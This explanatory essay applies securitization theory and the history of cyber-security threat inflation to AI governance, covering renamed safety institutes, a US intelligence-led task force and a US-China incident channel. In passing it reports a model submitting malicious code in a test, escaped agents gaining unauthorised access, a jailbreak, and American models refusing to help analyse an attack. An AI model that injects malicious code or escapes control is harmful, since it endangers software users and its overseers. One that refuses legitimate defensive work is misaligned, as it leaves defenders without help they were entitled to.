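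Mandatory reporting, like breach laws, can discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic exposed itself to criticism by searching its transcripts, and a developer that didn't search would have avoided it. Legislators could address this by also requiring developers to monitor their most dangerous tests and keep the records, so that failing to look would itself break the rules.

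## What changes when AI becomes a matter of national security?

In October 2026 President Trump assigned a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, to review how the US government learns of AI incidents. A consumer regulator or an emergency office could have led the review. Choosing the intelligence chief suggests that the state is what most needs protecting, and this can affect which dangers officials study, who sees the evidence and what governments feel entitled to do. Computer security went through a similar change from the 1990s onwards.

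### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of *securitization* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone successfully presents it as one. This takes four steps:

1. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, says that something faces a threat to its survival.
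2. The speaker identifies the endangered thing, which the theory calls the *referent object*. It is most often a state or nation, but it could be an economy, a religion or the environment.
3. An audience, such as a parliament, an ally or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The government takes exceptional measures that the audience would otherwise have resisted, such as secret spending or emergency powers.

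An attempt to securitize an issue, or present it as a security threat, succeeds only if the audience agrees. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) contrasts securitized issues with ordinary political ones, which attract debate and competing proposals. Governments deal with securitized issues faster, and may break normal legal and social rules to do so.

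We can't use the theory to determine whether a threat is real. A government that closes schools during an epidemic has securitized the disease, and may be right to do so. But Buzan and his colleagues thought that in the long run it is usually better to handle issues through ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

### From computer security to cyber security

Nissenbaum (2005) distinguished two ideas of security in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*. One came from computer science and concerned attacks on individual people's machines and data. The other reflected the concerns of national security agencies and of companies that own intellectual property. If a hospital's computers have a flaw, an engineer with the first idea in mind wants to patch it. An official with the second also wants to know which foreign power might use it, and may want to watch the hospital's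 network to find out. The two aims sometimes conflict, as with the Clipper chip, which would have helped the state by giving it a way into its own citizens' telephone calls.

Hansen and Nissenbaum describe "cyber security" as computer security plus securitization, and trace the change partly to computer scientists. The National Research Council committee that criticised the Orange Book in 1991 also warned that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb, and that the country's luck would soon run out.

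Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed that warnings about cyberattacks usually described a chain of disasters. In a 1996 RAND exercise, for example, attackers looted banks, crashed trains and aircraft, and cut the power at airbases. People who gave these warnings had no precedent to cite, as Cold War planners had with Hiroshima, so they were easy to accuse of exaggeration. But the predicted disasters were so large that the warnings were also risky to ignore. Officials made the scenarios more believable by connecting them to familiar problems such as viruses and card fraud, and began to treat careless computer users as a danger to the nation. Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe *technification*, which means presenting an issue as a technical question for experts and so hiding the political choices in it.

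Warnings about AI share some of these features. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people who fear one have to rely on scenarios. Technification is visible in Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered". This seemingly technical ruling also affects who gets a powerful model first and how long everyone else waits.

Estonia is a good example of a securitization that only partly worked. In spring 2007 its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and many Russian-speaking Estonians protested. Attackers then flooded the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks with traffic. The defence minister called it a national security situation, and the *New York Times* called it the first real war in cyberspace. NATO did not treat the flood as an armed attack on a member, and nobody could trace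 it to the Russian government. But NATO sent experts, adopted a policy on cyber defence and supported a new research centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that when officials called the hackers terrorists, any real grievances among the Russian speakers disappeared from international coverage.

### Did officials exaggerate the cyber threat?

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (2011), Brito and Watkins accused American officials, contractors and journalists of *threat inflation*, or creating more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compared the cybersecurity debate with the months before the invasion of Iraq. In 2002 anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper's story as evidence, although government experts had concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery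 rockets.

Much of the evidence for a cyber catastrophe was equally weak. A commission convened by the think tank CSIS reported in 2008 that America was losing a battle in cyberspace and that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see if it is locked. In their bestseller *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that could kill several thousand Americans and wreck the country's infrastructure in fifteen minutes. They suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, and that hackers had caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil. Official inquiries found no malicious software in the American case and attributed the Brazilian blackout to sooty insulators.

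Both the commission and Clarke complained that too much of the real evidence was classified. Brito and Watkins thought the public should therefore discount claims it could not check. They made an exception for Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran, because anyone could examine its code.

The Internet Governance Project's *Cyber security for people or nations* (2009) also criticised the commission for basing all cyber policy on national security, which it called "fundamentally misguided" because people and organisations routinely face crime and vandalism online.

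In Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, Jeremy Epstein defended the warnings about cyber threats. If strangers try your doorknob thousands of times a day, he wrote, you live in a bad neighbourhood. He argued that an adversary could deliberately cause a blackout like the accidental one of 2003, and observed that nobody demands an accurate public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. Still, he agreed that defence contractors were chasing money and that secrecy did harm, having seen software executives dismiss threats because nobody could show them hard data.

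Later attacks support parts of both arguments. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya cost companies around the world about $10 billion, by a White House estimate. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and stayed in some of them for at least five years. This was close to what Clarke and Knake had alleged without proof. But no publicly known attack has killed anywhere near the thousands of people they described. The 2024 warning met Brito and Watkins's standard much better than earlier warnings had, because the agencies published technical details that companies could use to search their own networks.

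Outsiders can already check some of the evidence about AI. Hugging Face had its own records of the July 2026 break-in, and METR examined the agents' transcripts. Outsiders have no such evidence about the jailbreak that led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Peter Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He also linked security to economic growth. The government's statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), likewise presented dealing with AI's risks as a condition for the growth ministers wanted. The British institute gained a team on criminal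 misuse, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

The government left out bias, which follows naturally from a security framing, because bias can harm people even when there is no adversary. For example, a computer system might wrongly refuse benefits to applicants from one district. Despite its new name, however, the institute did not limit itself to human attackers. In July 2026, its own test showed Mythos 5 submitting malicious code to a real software project.

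In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and became the industry's main contact for testing. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his plan for it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus seems to give low priority to dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as losing control of a future system. CAISI would also look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI.

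Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Brito and Watkins made a similar complaint about cyber policy. But Lutnick also wanted CAISI to protect national security, and Carvao (2025) called his language "somewhat contradictory". A month later, Carvao argued that the new name marked a choice between two visions of AI governance, and that speed and global competitiveness had taken priority over long-term risk and public accountability.

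Khlaaf (2025), speaking for the AI Now Institute, worried instead that the British government, in the name of security, would examine models superficially and approve them for military use before they were ready. An adversary might, for example, extract sensitive data that a military model was trained on. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". When the government announced the British institute's new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. A government that hopes for investment from a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, though that doesn't prove that the institute's tests are lenient.

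The best argument for a narrower remit is that it attracts less political opposition. Few people in any party object to testing whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, but a body that judges chatbots for bias will soon be drawn into disputes about free speech. Weapons specialists may also share more with an institute that works closely with defence agencies. CAISI survived under a president who had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and in 2026 both institutes reached testing agreements with Microsoft. But CAISI had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its old name, so its access to models predates the narrower remit, which may still have helped to preserve it.

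### From a new name to an exceptional measure

Neither renaming is a full securitization, because adopting a new name and forming a few partnerships breaks no rules. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 came much closer. Lutnick's department cited national security to restrict foreigners' use of two of Anthropic's models, a year after it had complained about regulation in the name of national security. The restriction also seemed to contradict the department's earlier advice on export law.

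The audience mattered less here than the theory suggests. Export law let the department write directly to one company, so it did not need to persuade Congress or the public. A wider audience heard the claim only after Anthropic had switched off the models, and many lawyers were sceptical.

Clayton's task force has a broader job. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and named it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its review of incident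 reporting is also meant to improve the government's response under existing powers. The review could help close the gap in federal reporting that Helen Toner criticised after the Hugging Face attack.

Clayton trained as a lawyer and spent much of his career outside intelligence. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017, he set up a unit on cyber matters. In 2018 the commission issued guidance on when companies should tell investors about cyber-attacks. This gave him experience, unusual for an intelligence chief, of making companies publish bad news. He told CNBC that he sees AI as a matter of national security and that halting its development would be a poor strategy, according to *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

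Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries, and that being first would make the risks easier to address. The threat he describes is to America's lead, so it becomes an argument for fewer limits on AI companies. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials used national security to justify limits on encryption.

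Whether the argument for speed is right depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance of a disastrous accident from 2 to 5 per cent, but lowers the chance that a rival wins from 50 to 30 per cent. If a rival's victory would bring a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is roughly

2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 per cent without hurrying, and 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 per cent with it.

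Hurrying is then slightly worse. If a rival's victory would bring a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is 12 per cent without hurrying and 11 per cent with it, so hurrying is slightly better. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't respond by hurrying too.

### A hotline between rivals

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's central government had presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local officials, companies and researchers. He thought this framing might harm China's AI ambitions by increasing tension with other countries.

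Each government has tended to see the other's warnings as tactics. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes 2024 talks in Switzerland where Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

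The release of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the American and Chinese governments and revived the idea of an emergency channel between them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an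 alert.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that closes a hospital. If the victim of the July attack had been a Chinese company, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert, but Chan's probably would not. Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the US government might learn of an escaped agent from the press or the Chinese government.

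A government may also hesitate to use the channel. A useful warning about an escaped agent would explain how it got out and what it can do, which would reveal a software flaw and an American model's abilities to a rival. Computer security has a precedent for such a channel. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and set up a dialogue on cyber crime with its own hotline. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese break-ins had fallen, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A hotline can reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it gives neither side a reason to stop doing something it finds useful.

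### What secrecy does to testing and disclosure

The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, shows how hard it can be to judge a security agency's advice. IBM had designed the cipher, and the NSA had advised on it without publicly explaining its reasons. Many people suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attacking ciphers, and found that this one resisted it unusually well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. On this point the suspicions were wrong. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. The machine that EFF built in 1998 could try every such key in

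2^56 / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days. The agency had helped to protect the cipher from one attack while leaving it open to another, and outsiders needed about twenty years to establish both facts. NIST chose the replacement through a public competition, in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. The winners were two Belgians.

The government's classified tests of AI could leave the public in a similar position. The NSA might find a dangerous ability that a developer had missed, and the developer might fix it. But if officials never publish even a general result, a hospital choosing between two models learns nothing from the test, and an independent researcher can't tell whether the examiners missed something. Secrecy is easier to justify for the details, since a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could be as dangerous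 as the model.

National security bodies can publish a good deal of useful information when they choose to, without including instructions for an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute announced that Mythos had completed both of its simulated attacks, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that prompt injection may have no complete fix.

Secrecy about flaws is harder to defend when the agency that receives a report would like to use the flaw itself. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. Dunn Cavelty (2014) recommended a cyber security policy that was "decidedly anti-vulnerability" and strongly protected privacy. Under such a policy, a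 government would want flaws repaired even when its own spies could exploit them. For AI, this would mean telling a developer about a jailbreak even if an intelligence agency might want to use it on foreign chatbots.

China has gone much further in treating vulnerabilities as a national resource. Since September 2021 its rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and have restricted what researchers may tell foreigners other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used around the world, to the foundation that maintains it. This followed the recommended practice of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company because the company had not told the government promptly. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic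 Council concluded in 2023 that reports to the ministry also reach China's main civilian intelligence agency. That prospect gives researchers a reason to stay silent and foreign companies a reason to distrust even genuine reports from China.

Rivalry can also make people judge a tool by the country it comes from. GLM-5.2, the open model that helped Hugging Face analyse the July attack, came from a Chinese developer. There may be good reasons to check such a model for hidden faults, but a blanket ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without it when American models refused to help.
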